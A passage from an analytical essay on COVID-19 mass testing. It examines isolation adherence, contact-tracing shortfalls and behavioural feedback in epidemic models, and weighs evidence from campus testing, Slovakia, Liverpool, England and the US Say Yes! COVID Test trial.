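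Bodas and Peleg surveyed adults in Israel in late February and again in March 2020 (*Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, 2020). Their earlier paper on the February survey reported that 94% of people said they would comply with quarantine if the state made up their lost wages, and fewer than 57% if it did not. The question was hypothetical, and people who want compensation have a reason to exaggerate how much it matters to them.

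Before the pandemic, workers in the United States had no general right to paid sick leave. A law of March 2020 gave many of them up to two weeks of it for COVID-19, but exempted companies with 500 or more employees. The requirement expired on 31 December 2020, close to the winter peak. Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth (2020), in *COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten the Curve in the United States*, compared states where workers gained this right with states where they already had sick pay. They estimated that the law prevented about 400 confirmed cases per state per day. The law probably did prevent some cases, but an effect that large is hard to believe, because the country was then confirming only about 500 cases per state per day.

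Sick pay may have mattered even more for participation in testing. A cleaner who would lose two weeks' wages after a positive result has a good reason not to get tested, and if she doesn't, a survey of people who tested positive won't include her. The Safra Center's plan set aside $30 billion for income support, partly so that people could afford to get tested. Mina's plan made the tests cheap but did little to reduce what a positive result would cost people.

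### How few contacts the tracers reached

The Safra Center's plan also needed tracers to find the people each patient had met. Siddarth and Weyl's calculation for precise tracing assumed tracers would find 75% of cases and test about 12 people for each one.

Lash, Moonan and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020*, followed 74,185 cases through 14 local and state health departments between June and October. Tracers interviewed 59% of the patients, and only 33% named any contacts. Tracers notified 71% of the people named, or 0.7 contacts per case. If every patient had named as many people as those who did name someone, the departments would have had about 218,000 contacts to call instead of 75,000.

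Results varied widely with the caseload. One rural department, where tracers often went door to door and people knew them, interviewed all 40 of its patients, and every one named contacts. A suburban department with almost 9,000 cases interviewed a third of its patients and got contacts from 7%. This fits the objection Taipale and colleagues made in May that tracing breaks down when cases outnumber tracers.

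Contact tracing was also slow. In the summer of 2020, the median health department interviewed 57% of patients within 24 hours of receiving the report, according to Spencer, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments*. In nine of the places that Lash and colleagues studied, contacts typically learned of their exposure within six days of the patient's test. Siddarth and Weyl's calculation required isolating infected contacts about a day and a half after they caught the virus.

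More staff would have helped only partly, because many patients whom tracers reached would not name their contacts. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, health workers investigated 77% of cases, but 48% of cases produced no contacts, according to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties*. A quarter of the named contacts never answered the phone. In the survey by Oeltmann and colleagues, 73% of contacts had learned of their exposure from the infected person, and only 13.5% completed a call with a tracer.

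Researchers disagree about how much contact tracing achieved. In *Looking under the lamp-post*, Bayly, Stoddard and colleagues (2023) multiplied the chances of success at each step of tracing and concluded that American tracing identified at most about 1.65% of transmissions. Their scenario for East Asia gives 62.7%, but they found no data on how complete tracing was there and assumed success rates of 90% to 100% for most steps. In *Estimated COVID-19 Cases and Hospitalizations Averted by Case Investigation and Contact Tracing*, Rainisch, Jeon and colleagues (2022) estimated that tracing programmes prevented 1.11 to 1.36 million cases over 60 days in the winter of 2020–21.

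The higher estimate credits the programmes with isolating both the patients they interviewed and those patients' contacts. But according to Oeltmann and colleagues, 83% of patients who completed an interview isolated for at least five days, as did 78% of those who were not interviewed. Most of the interviewed patients would therefore probably have isolated anyway. Tracing prevented some infections, but far too few to replace mass testing.

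### What half adherence does to R

The earlier formula for R under testing counted only people who would both take the tests and isolate if positive. Separating the two gives:

R = R(before testing) × (1 − participation × adherence × share of infectiousness removed)

The table starts from an R of 1.5. It uses figures from Larremore et al. for weekly testing and from their university for testing twice a week.

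| Who tests, and how often | R if everyone isolates | R if 80% isolate | R if 50% isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, twice a week | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Everyone, every week | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Three quarters, twice a week | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

With 50% adherence, the epidemic keeps growing under all three programmes, including the one in which every American tests weekly. If half the country tests twice a week, adherence has to reach 83% just to hold infections level.

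Mina's forecast of December 2020 looks better because it started from an R of about 1.26. With 80% adherence, R falls to 0.86, and infections halve in a little over three weeks instead of 12 days. With 50% adherence, R is almost exactly 1. Imperfect isolation would therefore have delayed the result Mina forecast if people isolated as often as Americans generally reported, and prevented it if they isolated as often as the home testers did.

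The formula slightly understates the benefit of testing because it assumes that people who don't isolate change nothing. Someone who goes to work after testing positive may still wear a mask or cancel a visit to their grandmother.

### Caution that follows the death count

These calculations also treat the R before testing as fixed. In the autumn of 2020 it was well below 2.5, partly because Americans were wearing masks, avoiding restaurants and working from home. They took these precautions because people were dying, and might stop if deaths fell.

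Andrew Atkeson, the UCLA economist who had worked with Mina on the costs and benefits of screening, thought this was the main fact about the epidemic. In *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, Atkeson (2021) ran a standard epidemic model of the United States, in which people behave the same way throughout. The model produced one enormous wave, with over 30,000 deaths a day at its peak, and the epidemic ended by the autumn of 2020. Actual deaths never reached 10,000 a day, and the epidemic continued beyond that autumn.

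Atkeson compared the effect of behaviour to a car's cruise control, which keeps the speed fairly steady on a hilly road. When deaths rise, people stay home and governments order closures, which slows the epidemic. The epidemic speeds up again after deaths fall, as people go out and governments reopen. Deaths therefore stay within a fairly narrow band.

He took two ideas from Tomas Philipson, an economist who had studied HIV. The first is that people protect themselves while a disease is common and stop when it becomes rare, which lets the disease return. The second is that when a government programme reduces infections, people take fewer precautions, which cancels part of the benefit.

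This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach zero, because people's willingness to take burdensome precautions almost disappears as prevalence approaches zero. If most people still have no immunity, R without those precautions is above 1, and cases rise again. In *COVID's Lessons for Future Modeling of Pandemics* (2021), Atkeson concluded that the epidemic would end only when enough people were immune for R to stay below 1 with pre-pandemic behaviour. With an R0 of 2.5, that means fewer than 40% of people are still susceptible.

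### A worked example

A short equation shows what this does to a testing programme:

R = R0 × (1 − *t*) × exp(−*k* × daily deaths)

Here R0 is the value of R with normal behaviour and no immunity, *t* is the share of transmission that testing removes, and *k* measures how strongly people react to deaths. If daily deaths are low, R is above 1 and deaths rise. If they are high, people become cautious, R drops below 1 and deaths fall. They settle where R equals 1, which is at:

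daily deaths = ln(R0 × (1 − *t*)) ÷ *k*

With an R0 of 2.5 and no testing, the logarithm is 0.92. If testing removes 30% of transmission, it is 0.56. Deaths therefore settle about 39% lower, whatever the value of *k*. The epidemic ends only if *t* is above 0.6, because R then stays below 1 even when nobody is afraid.

The equation simplifies the one in Atkeson's *Online Appendix for “Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics”* (2021), where transmission also falls exponentially with daily deaths. His version has a separate term, corresponding to (1 − *t*) here, for influences that don't depend on deaths, such as the seasons or a testing programme. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha used the same form. The example leaves out immunity, the seasons and the delay between infection and death, so its numbers are only illustrative.

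With Atkeson's initial value for *k*, each additional 1,000 deaths a day cut transmission by about half. Late in 2020, the reaction in his model weakened to 37.5% of its original strength, a change he called pandemic fatigue.

| Transmission removed by testing | Deaths a day, original caution | Deaths a day, after fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,210 | 3,230 |
| 30% | 740 | 1,970 |
| 50% | 290 | 790 |
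| More than 60% | falls to zero | falls to zero |

A testing programme that removes 30% of transmission saves many lives in either column. But if fatigue sets in at the same time, deaths settle at a higher level than they would have with neither testing nor fatigue, and most people would probably conclude that the tests had failed.

Mina's programme would probably have cut transmission by about 30%. If half the country tests twice a week and 75% of those who test positive isolate, *t* is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.3. With fixed behaviour and a starting R of 1.26, that brings R down to 0.88, and infections shrink towards zero. But when people relax as deaths fall, as the equation assumes, R climbs back to 1 and the decline stops. Cutting transmission by more than 60% would have required about 94% of the country to test twice a week, with 80% of those who tested positive isolating.

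The feedback is delayed, which strengthens the case for fast testing. Atkeson assumed an average of 30 days between serious illness and a reported death, so about six generations of infections would pass before people reacted. At an R of 0.88, infections would roughly halve in that time. But people also watched case counts, so the real delay was probably shorter.

Immunity also lowers the threshold. According to a CDC estimate that Atkeson cites, 83 million Americans, or a quarter of the population, had caught the virus by the end of 2020. If they were all immune, testing would have needed to remove about 47% of transmission rather than 60%. With 80% adherence, that would have taken 73% of the country testing twice a week, still far more than Mina asked for.

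Atkeson's full model leads to a similar conclusion about temporary measures. He simulated a package of testing, tracing, masks and distancing that ran from May 2020 to May 2022. He describes it as cutting transmission in half, although the equations in the appendix imply a cut of about 40%. Without a vaccine, the package delayed deaths but hardly prevented any, and the long-run toll was 1.27 million with or without it. With vaccination from January 2021, the same package reduced the toll from 672,000 to 292,000.

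That first result depends on the package being too weak to end the epidemic. Atkeson set R0 at 3 in winter, so even halving transmission leaves R at 1.5 once people stop worrying. Even in his model, a programme that removed more than two thirds of transmission would have ended the epidemic, although the country would then have had to keep the virus from returning from abroad. His argument therefore rules out reaching zero only for a moderately successful programme.

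### Fear, orders and foot traffic

The cruise-control account depends on people responding to deaths, and the best evidence that they did is phone location data. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used this data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and May 2020, and found that visits fell by about 60%.

To find out how much of this was due to stay-at-home orders, they compared similar businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. Customer numbers fell sharply on both sides, and the orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points.

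Goolsbee and Syverson attributed most of the rest to fear. Visits began falling before the orders, they fell more where more people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When some places lifted their orders, business recovered by only about 5%.

In a later analysis, *Research update drivers of economic decline*, Goolsbee and Syverson found that orders still changed visits by only 8% or 9% in the summer and winter of 2020. In the summer, people responded mainly to recent local deaths, as Atkeson's model assumes. From October, they responded more to total deaths since the start of the pandemic. This fits the model less well because that total never falls, so people in places that have had many deaths may stay somewhat cautious even when the virus is rare.

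The border comparison has limits. An order in Illinois may also frighten people in Iowa, and the method would then count part of the order's effect as fear. Visits to shops are also a poor measure of parties, church services and family dinners. Syverson pointed out in an article from Chicago Booth, his university's business school, that the result does not mean lockdowns were useless. People deciding whether to go out think mostly about their own risk, and a healthy 25-year-old can infect others at little risk to himself.

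The findings on fear were a problem for the testing plans. They implied that the orders did little to lower R, so a governor could not keep R low while cases fell simply by leaving the orders in place.

### Lower risk, fatigue and politics

People often say that Americans "lost their fear" of the virus, which can mean at least three things. Someone who eats out because few people nearby are infected is responding to lower risk, and will probably stop when cases rise. Someone who was careful in April but is tired of it by November, when the danger is just as great, is fatigued. In a politically divided country, one group may never have been very careful, whatever the risk. Of these, only the response to lower risk automatically grows as testing reduces infections.

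Testing seems to have fallen in early 2021 mostly because the risk was lower. It fell between mid-January and mid-February, but cases fell faster, by well over half. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans worried about catching the virus dropped from about half in February to about a third in March. By then tens of millions had received a vaccine dose and had good reason to worry less. Atkeson's model also matches deaths in the first three months of 2021 without any further fatigue.

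Better evidence of fatigue comes from 2020. Crane, Shermock and colleagues (2021), in *Change in Reported Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed a panel of American adults from April to November. The share who stayed at home except for essential activities and exercise fell from about 80% to about 42%. Reported deaths were roughly as high in late November as in early April, so lower risk can't explain much of the change. But over the same months, the share who wore masks rose from 39% to 89%. People seem to have given up the most burdensome precautions and kept an easy one, which may reflect learning as much as fatigue.

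Atkeson's estimate of fatigue is weaker evidence than it looks. He placed the midpoint of the change at 26 November 2020, Thanksgiving Day, because his model otherwise produced too small a winter wave. Holiday travel, cold weather that kept people indoors, or a belief that better treatment had made the disease less dangerous would have looked like fatigue in the model. He set three of its main parameters by trial and error, and reported that it fitted some other places less well. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2021), in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, found that a simpler version needed very large shifts in transmission, both between regions and over time, that deaths did not explain. Those shifts could reflect fatigue, politics, weather or anything else the model leaves out.

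Caution differed by party, though the differences were hard to separate from other causes. Early in the pandemic, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, found that people in Republican areas distanced less than people in Democratic ones, even after allowing for differences such as population density. There was still a gap in early 2022, when 30% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans told YouGov they would isolate for more than ten days if they had COVID-19 with symptoms (*How long would you isolate*). Republicans were more likely to choose exactly five days, which the CDC recommended by then, so some of the gap was between people who would follow the guidelines and people who would go beyond them.

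Atkeson suggested comparing regions' deaths with their economic losses about six months into the epidemic, to separate the effect of weak caution from that of a more contagious environment. If regions differ because the virus spreads more easily in some, those with more deaths should also have lost more economic activity, as frightened people stayed home. Regions with more deaths should have lost less if the difference is that people there react less to the same danger, though in practice regions differ in both ways.

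The data are therefore good enough to show that people responded to risk, and fairly good on fatigue. They don't let us say confidently how much each contributed to the winter wave. National averages also show little about political differences, because an average of 50% caution could mean that everyone was half careful, or that half the country was careful and the other half was not. The second case is much worse for a testing programme if the careless half also refuses tests.

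### Could testing have kept people careful?

Atkeson's argument is about burdensome precautions, and advocates of testing could reply that a home test is hardly burdensome. Giving up restaurants for a year is a large sacrifice, while a swab takes a few minutes and would have been free to the user under Mina's plan. People who return to restaurants when deaths fall might well keep testing themselves. In Atkeson's own simulations, testing continues at full strength however few people are dying.

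A positive result also gives people a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the national death count. In the English survey of April 2021, 84% of people with symptoms followed the rules while they waited for a result, and 98% of all those surveyed did in the first 24 hours after a positive result. People may have overstated their compliance because isolation was required by law and the interviewers found them through the official tracing system, but the difference is about what one would expect if people are more careful once they know they are infected.

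The American survey supports the same view over a longer period. Oeltmann and colleagues found that the share of infected people who isolated for at least five days stayed about the same from early 2020 to March 2022, even as cases rose and fell. Quarantine among people who had only been exposed peaked at 68.5% in November 2020 and declined until June 2021, partly because vaccinated people no longer had to quarantine. Americans seem to have remained willing to protect others when they knew they were infected, but to have become less willing to stay home when they only might be infected.

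Confirming positive results would probably have made people more willing to isolate. Atkeson and colleagues found screening well worth its cost, even though people in their model become less cautious as deaths fall. In Atkeson's models, testing reduced deaths and allowed more ordinary life, so he could recommend mass testing while doubting that temporary measures would end the epidemic.

Near-elimination, however, required people without symptoms to keep testing when hardly anyone they knew was ill. The evidence for steady adherence comes from people who had already decided to take a test, so it can't show how many others would have kept testing every few days. The business owner imagined in the AIER article, who gives up after two months of negative results, would not appear in any of these surveys. Employers and universities could require testing, but Mina's plan was voluntary, and only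 trials in real communities could show whether people use free tests when nobody makes them.

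## What happened where mass testing was tried, 2020 to 2022

A few places tested large numbers of healthy people. Some American universities required students to test at least weekly for a whole academic year. Slovakia tested most of its population in one weekend in autumn 2020. Liverpool, and later all of England, offered free tests to anyone who wanted them. The closest anyone came to trying Mina's plan was in 2021, when the US government gave boxes of 25 home tests to households in several communities.

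The universities got the best results. They could also expel people who refused.

### The campus model

In July 2020, when colleges were deciding whether to bring students back, *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) simulated an 80-day semester with 5,000 students. In the model, ten students arrive infected, and ten more catch the virus off campus each week. Without testing, each infected student infects 2.5 others on average (R = 2.5). The test costs $10, misses 30% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy students. Anyone who tests positive or develops symptoms moves to an isolation dormitory about eight hours later and infects nobody after that.

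If the college isolates only students with symptoms, almost the whole campus catches the virus. The table shows how much testing helps. It also includes an optimistic case, with an R of 1.5 and five infections a week from outside, and a pessimistic case, with an R of 3.5 and 25 a week from outside.

| Screening | Infections, R = 1.5 | Infections, R = 2.5 | Infections, R = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 1,067 | 4,970 | 4,991 |
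| Weekly test | 188 | 1,840 | 4,991 |
| Every 3 days | 103 | 379 | 2,373 |
| Every 2 days | 85 | 243 | 998 |
| Daily test | 69 | 162 | 481 |

In the middle column, infections drop sharply between weekly testing and testing every three days because R falls below 1. By a rough calculation from the model's inputs, R is about 1.3 with weekly tests and 0.8 with a test every three days. Weekly testing works very well on a campus where people wear masks and keep their distance, but it is useless where they don't. The national plans also depended on masks and distancing, but a college can see within days whether people are taking these precautions.

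Even with daily testing, about 110 of the 162 infections come from off campus. Frequent testing keeps infected students from starting outbreaks but doesn't prevent others from catching the virus in town.

In Paltiel and colleagues' model, daily testing puts an average of 116 students in the isolation dormitory, and only 21 of them are infected. The rest are there because of false positives. Raising the test's specificity from 98% to 99.7% cuts the number of uninfected students there from 95 to 15. Paltiel and colleagues assumed that a second test would release the uninfected students within a day, which requires a good laboratory nearby.

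They judged that testing every two days, which would cost $470 per student for the semester, was the best value when R is 2.5. Testing the whole United States that often would have taken 165 million tests a day.

### Illinois, Cornell and Duke

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which has about 35,000 undergraduates, built its own testing system in the summer of 2020. Its scientists developed a saliva PCR test that skipped a slow preparation step, and aimed to run up to 20,000 tests a day with results in hours. Ranoa, Holland and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university*, report that the university ran more than a million tests that autumn and that nobody in the university community died of COVID-19 or was hospitalized with it. They estimate that deaths in the surrounding county were less than a quarter of the number expected.

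The Illinois researchers did not expect testing alone to stop cases from growing. They calculated that weekly testing would multiply R by 0.71 and twice-weekly testing would multiply it by 0.45. These estimates were deliberately cautious. The University of Colorado estimated that twice-weekly rapid tests would reduce R by 80%, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.2. Without any precautions, the Illinois researchers expected an R of nearly 3 on campus. Twice-weekly testing would have lowered that to about 1.35, so cases would have kept growing. In a more detailed simulation, masks and distancing alone also left R above 1. Adding twice-weekly tests lowered it to 0.35, provided that every student complied.

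The University of Illinois had 448 cases within days or weeks of reopening, according to *Evaluation of reopening strategies for educational institutions during COVID-19*. Many of these students were probably infected before they arrived, but others caught the virus at parties, and some went to parties knowing that they had tested positive. The university told undergraduates to stay in their rooms for two weeks except for essential activities and began disciplining students who broke the rules, and cases then fell.

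The absence of student deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds, because under the assumptions of Paltiel and colleagues, a college would expect only one student death in about 6,700 infections. The county's death toll is more informative because it includes older people. However, it is compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and Illinois also required masks and distancing.

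Cornell tested undergraduates twice a week, graduate students once a week, and employees between twice a week and once every two weeks, depending on how often they came in. Simulations by Frazier, Cashore and colleagues had persuaded the university to reopen. Their paper, *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (2022), reports fewer than 1,044 infections among students and employees in the academic year 2020–21. That is about 4% of them, and Cornell was testing often enough to find most infections. The CDC estimated that a quarter of the US population had been infected by the end of 2020.

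Cornell's modellers were unusually cautious about forecasting. In June 2020, their baseline prediction was about 250 infections, but uncertainty about a single input could change it by more than 500. They therefore asked whether the university could control an epidemic across the whole range of plausible inputs, and made sure it could test more often if they were wrong.

In the spring, Cornell tested athletes and members of fraternities and sororities three times a week because contact tracing showed that they spread the virus more than other students. When a cluster appeared among business students in March 2021, the university locked them down for a week and doubled their testing.

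Duke saved laboratory capacity by pooling samples: it tested several people's swabs together and retested them separately only if the pool was positive. Denny, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Pooled Surveillance Testing Program for Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infections*, found 84 infections among 10,265 students between August and mid-October, and about half of the infected students had no symptoms. Duke stayed open for ten weeks of classes without a serious outbreak, according to *Pooled testing for SARS-CoV-2, options for efficiency at scale*. But in March 2021, fraternity recruitment parties led to a much larger outbreak, and Duke ordered its undergraduates to stay in their rooms or apartments for a week.

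Universities were not randomly assigned to test or not, so comparisons between them are only rough evidence of what testing did. Frazier and colleagues point out that Cornell had fewer infections than many universities of similar size that taught only online. But Cornell is in Ithaca, a small city four or five hours' drive from New York City, and a quarter of its students stayed away, which may also have kept infections down. *Higher education responses to COVID-19 in the United States* compares 144 counties whose colleges taught mostly in person. Counties where colleges ran any tests had fewer cases and deaths on average than counties where colleges ran none. But colleges that could afford tests probably differed in other ways too, and "any tests" covers everything from testing sick students to testing everyone weekly.

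Screening did not keep out infections from the surrounding area. *Safe reopening of college campuses during COVID-19* reports that cases at the ten University of California campuses were low in September and October 2020 and then rose to a peak in January, following the same course as cases in their counties. Many students caught the virus over Thanksgiving and the winter holidays and tested positive when they returned to campus.

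Cornell's success lasted through the spring of 2021, but Omicron, a more contagious variant, ended it that December. Early that month, 97% of Cornell's students were vaccinated and 99.8% of required weekly tests took place on schedule, according to *Booster vaccination protection against SARS-CoV-2 infections in young adults*. Cornell still recorded more than 900 cases in one week and closed the campus. Omicron's R was too high for weekly testing to contain, even with almost perfect participation.

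### What a university can require

Cornell could make testing a condition of studying there, which its modellers used as an argument for reopening. In surveys, many students said they would return to Ithaca even if all classes were online, and Cornell would then have found it hard to make them test. The modellers concluded that in many of the scenarios where a large outbreak was likely with students on campus, one was also likely with online teaching.

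A university also controls what happens after a positive result. It can move a student into an empty dormitory, bring meals, and let the student follow lectures online. The student loses little or no income and usually has no children to look after. If that fails, the university can send the student home, which protects the campus but passes the risk to the student's family.

An American governor in 2020 had few of these powers. Courts might have allowed some compulsory testing, but no state could have kept 10 million people out of their workplaces for long because they missed a test. The University of Illinois and Cornell also had their own scientists and built laboratories to test populations of tens of thousands, and Cornell's veterinary college already had experience testing large numbers of animals. Testing the whole country twice a week would have taken 94 million tests a day.

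The campuses are still good evidence that frequent testing with fast results can control the spread of the virus. Such testing kept outbreaks small for months among young people in shared housing, who are a hard group to protect.

### Slovakia's two weekends

Slovakia, a country of 5.5 million people, tried something close to universal testing. In late October 2020 it ran a pilot in four badly affected counties. On 31 October and 1 November it offered a rapid antigen test to everyone aged 10 to 65 and to older people who still worked. About 3.6 million people, roughly two thirds of the population, took the test, and 1% of them tested positive. The following weekend, the government repeated the testing in the 45 of 79 counties with the highest share of positives.

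Testing was officially voluntary, but people needed a certificate of a negative result to go to work, and those who refused a test had to stay at home. Anyone who tested positive had to quarantine for ten days, along with everyone in their household.

In the 45 counties that tested twice, the share of people testing positive fell by 58% in a week. Martin Pavelka and colleagues, who analysed the campaign, compared this with what would have happened if infections had kept growing by 4.4% a day. A week of such growth would have raised prevalence by 35%, so prevalence was about 70% lower than it would have been. *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence against several types of respiratory virus* cites this 70% figure in favour of mass testing.

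The estimate has no comparison group of untested Slovaks, and other measures changed at about the same time. The government closed secondary schools and indoor restaurants and imposed a partial curfew in October. Pavelka and colleagues' own modelling suggested that these restrictions could not explain the whole drop unless households were also quarantining. But *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions* warns that the Slovak analysis could not separate the effect of testing from the effect of the restrictions.

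Part of the 58% fall also reflects quarantine rather than a drop in the number of people infected. A ten-day quarantine that began on 1 November was still running on the second weekend, so most of the people who had tested positive were at home and missing from the second count. Keeping them at home was valuable, since only infected people who are out and about can start new outbreaks, but new infections may not have fallen by as much.

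A better comparison is between counties just above and just below the cut-off for a second round. Nobody knew the cut-off before the first round, so these counties should have been similar apart from the extra weekend of testing. *The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19* makes this comparison and finds that the second round reduced infections by about 25–30% two weeks later, after which the effect faded. This estimate does not include the effect of the first round. A modelling study of a single round of mass testing found a similar reduction of 20–30%, which also soon disappeared.

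A single round of testing could only lower infections temporarily, because it didn't change how the virus spread afterward. If infections in Slovakia had fallen by 58% and then started growing by 4.4% a day again, they would have returned to their earlier level in 20 days. The remaining restrictions delayed the rebound somewhat. By December cases were rising quickly, and the government imposed another lockdown before Christmas. It brought back mass testing in January and required a recent negative test to go to work, but a more contagious variant was spreading by then. In February 2021 Slovakia had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world.

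Mina had cited Slovakia in *Time* in November 2020, when only the initial drop in infections was visible. Slovakia was fair evidence that a country could test most of its people in a weekend and that infections would drop. But Mina was proposing tests every four days for months, and Slovakia had shown only that people would get tested once or twice when they could not otherwise go to work.

### Liverpool and England

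Liverpool offered free rapid tests to all of its roughly 500,000 residents from 6 November 2020, with about 2,000 soldiers helping to run the test sites. Testing was voluntary, and about a quarter of residents took a test in the first month, many of them only once. Turnout was lowest in poor neighbourhoods, where infection was more common, and people there told researchers they feared losing income if they had to isolate.

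The test disappointed many doctors. In people without symptoms, it detected only about 40% of the infections that PCR found, although it did better when the viral load was high. Critics objected that the government was starting an expensive screening programme without a proper trial, and that people with false negative results might visit elderly relatives. Mina would have answered that PCR was the wrong comparison. The objection about the missing trial was harder to answer, because the city had not randomly chosen any neighbourhoods to go without testing.

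Researchers therefore had to construct a comparison afterwards. *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing* uses a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of neighbourhoods elsewhere in England that matched Liverpool's in earlier hospital admissions and social conditions. Admissions are a better measure than cases here, since a city that tests more people will find more cases. The paper estimates that Liverpool had 43% fewer COVID-19 admissions than its comparison areas in the first month, and 25% fewer over the whole period to 2 January 2021. For the wider city region, the estimate is 32% fewer.

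The first-month estimate looks too large. If a quarter of residents had tested every week and 80% of those who tested positive had isolated, R would have fallen by about 13%, by the formula used earlier. Because admissions follow infections by a week or more, they would have fallen by something like 15% on average over the four weeks. Most of the people who came for a test did not return every week, which would have made the effect smaller.

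Tests may have done more than the formula allows if they reached people with many contacts, such as carers and shop workers. But Liverpool had entered the strictest level of local restrictions in mid-October, and its cases were already falling when the testing began three weeks later. A national lockdown then covered both Liverpool and the comparison areas for most of November. The statistical matching may not have fully adjusted for the effect of Liverpool's earlier restrictions.

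The benefit was greatest while the soldiers were there and many people were getting tested within a short time. It shrank as test sites closed. In early January, cases rose steeply in Liverpool, as they did across England.

England's larger programme began in April 2021, when the government offered everyone two free rapid tests a week. Secondary school pupils had started testing twice weekly in March. If everyone had tested twice a week, England would have used about 16 million tests a day. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that by late May the health service had distributed 691 million rapid tests and people had reported results for 96 million. At 16 million a day, the reported tests would have lasted six days. People certainly used many tests without reporting them, since they had little reason to report a negative result, but even all 691 million would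 have lasted only 43 days.

Free tests were offered throughout England, which left no area without them for comparison. Vaccination was reducing deaths at the same time, and the government lifted most remaining restrictions in July 2021. Cases rose that summer and reached a record in the winter, while free tests were still available. The programme ended for most people on 1 April 2022. It may have prevented many infections, and probably did around Christmas 2021, when families were using tests before they met, but it did not keep R below 1 for long.

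### Say Yes! COVID Test

The American trial came closest to Mina's proposal because people tested themselves at home with free tests. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the trial, "Say Yes! COVID Test", on 31 March 2021. They wanted to learn whether frequent home testing reduced transmission in a community, and hoped that up to 160,000 people would test three times a week for a month (CDC (2021)).

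The programme started in Pitt County, North Carolina, in April and in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which includes Chattanooga, in May. Each household could get one kit of 25 tests, online or from a church, school or other local group. According to *At-home testing to mitigate community transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Ciccone, Conserve and colleagues, 2021), one or two healthy people in each household were supposed to test three times a week until the kit ran out. For two people, that takes about four weeks. Organisers advertised on television, at bus shelters and on billboards, and reminded people to keep testing.

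Distribution went well. *Exploring barriers and facilitators* (Cross, DeFosset and colleagues, 2023) reports that households took 24,582 kits in Pitt County and 38,933 in Hamilton County, or almost 1.6 million tests in total. Pitt County has about 170,000 residents, and its 614,550 tests were enough for half of them to test every four days for about a month, the schedule Mina had described in *Time*.

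If two people in every Pitt County household with a kit had followed the instructions, 29% of residents would have been testing three times a week. If 80% of those who tested positive had also isolated, R would have fallen by nearly a fifth. If everyone had started at once, new infections after four weeks would have been about two thirds lower than without the tests. An effect that large should have been visible even in rough data.

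Ciccone and colleagues planned to compare each county's recorded cases, hospital admissions and levels of virus in sewage with those of several groups of counties in the same state. One group matched the county on age and race, for example, another on income and another on the recent course of infections and vaccination. Only two counties were getting tests, so the researchers acknowledged in advance that they lacked the statistical power to test whether the programme worked, and they called their planned analysis "strictly descriptive".

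Timing made the comparison harder. North Carolina's governor ended the mask mandate in May, and 37% of Pitt County's population was fully vaccinated by 7 June. Interest in testing had also fallen sharply. Laboratories in the state ran 73,092 tests on one day in December but only 15,466 on 8 June (Blythe (2021)). The county's health director, John Silvernail, knew that some people were using the kits because they called to ask what to do about a positive result, but he could not know how many kits were unused.

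A smaller study within the programme was meant to answer that. Its organisers expected about 5,000 people to report their test results and behaviour, but the final number was 338, according to the study's registry entry, Duke University's *Rapid Acceleration for Diagnostics in Underserved Populations*.

The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which helped lead the programme, later listed three major findings: community groups are good at distributing tests, testing can affect people's behaviour, and sewage is a good way to monitor the virus. It did not list an estimate of how much the tests reduced transmission, which is what the CDC and NIH had set out to learn. If infections had fallen by anywhere near two thirds compared with similar counties, the institute would surely have listed that first.

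### The Michigan result

The trial's one positive estimate came from Michigan. Between 4 June and 11 August 2021, households in Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti received 20,000 kits containing 500,000 tests. Researchers compared the two cities, which have about 40% of Washtenaw County's population, with the rest of the county. UMass Chan Medical School's *New research shows value of at-home antigen tests* reports that infection rates in the two areas were similar while households were receiving the kits. Two months later, during the Delta wave, rates were significantly lower in the two cities, a difference the researchers estimated at 40 fewer cases a day.

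That is a very large effect for two cities with about 145,000 residents. Forty cases a day is about 28 per 100,000 people, slightly more than the national rate of recorded cases in mid-October 2021. The estimate also assumes that the trends in the two parts of the county would otherwise have stayed parallel.

The way the county counted cases could explain much of the difference. Its figures came mostly from PCR tests, and people rarely reported home results to the health department. Someone in Ann Arbor with free tests could find out at home that they were infected and never take a PCR test. A neighbour outside the city would have gone to a clinic and been counted. Free home tests would then lower the case count even if they prevented no infections. The researchers recognised this problem but could not check it, because the county had no figures for how many PCR tests each city's residents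 took. Hospital admissions, which the Liverpool researchers used, would have been less affected by this problem.

Vaccination could also explain the pattern in Ann Arbor, where the vaccination rate was above average, but not in Ypsilanti, where it was below average. Ann Arbor's cases jumped in late August and early September, about when university students came back. The University of Michigan required its students and staff to be vaccinated that autumn, which would have helped Ann Arbor more than the rest of the county.

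The most useful finding is that households used a few of their 25 tests over the summer, when there was little virus around, and saved the rest until the Delta wave began. The evidence is thin, because only 8.5% of the 178,785 households in six communities that ordered kits through the programme's app recorded any results there, but this pattern is what one would expect. Apurv Soni, who led the research, approved, calling people responsible users who know to "use them when cases are rising".

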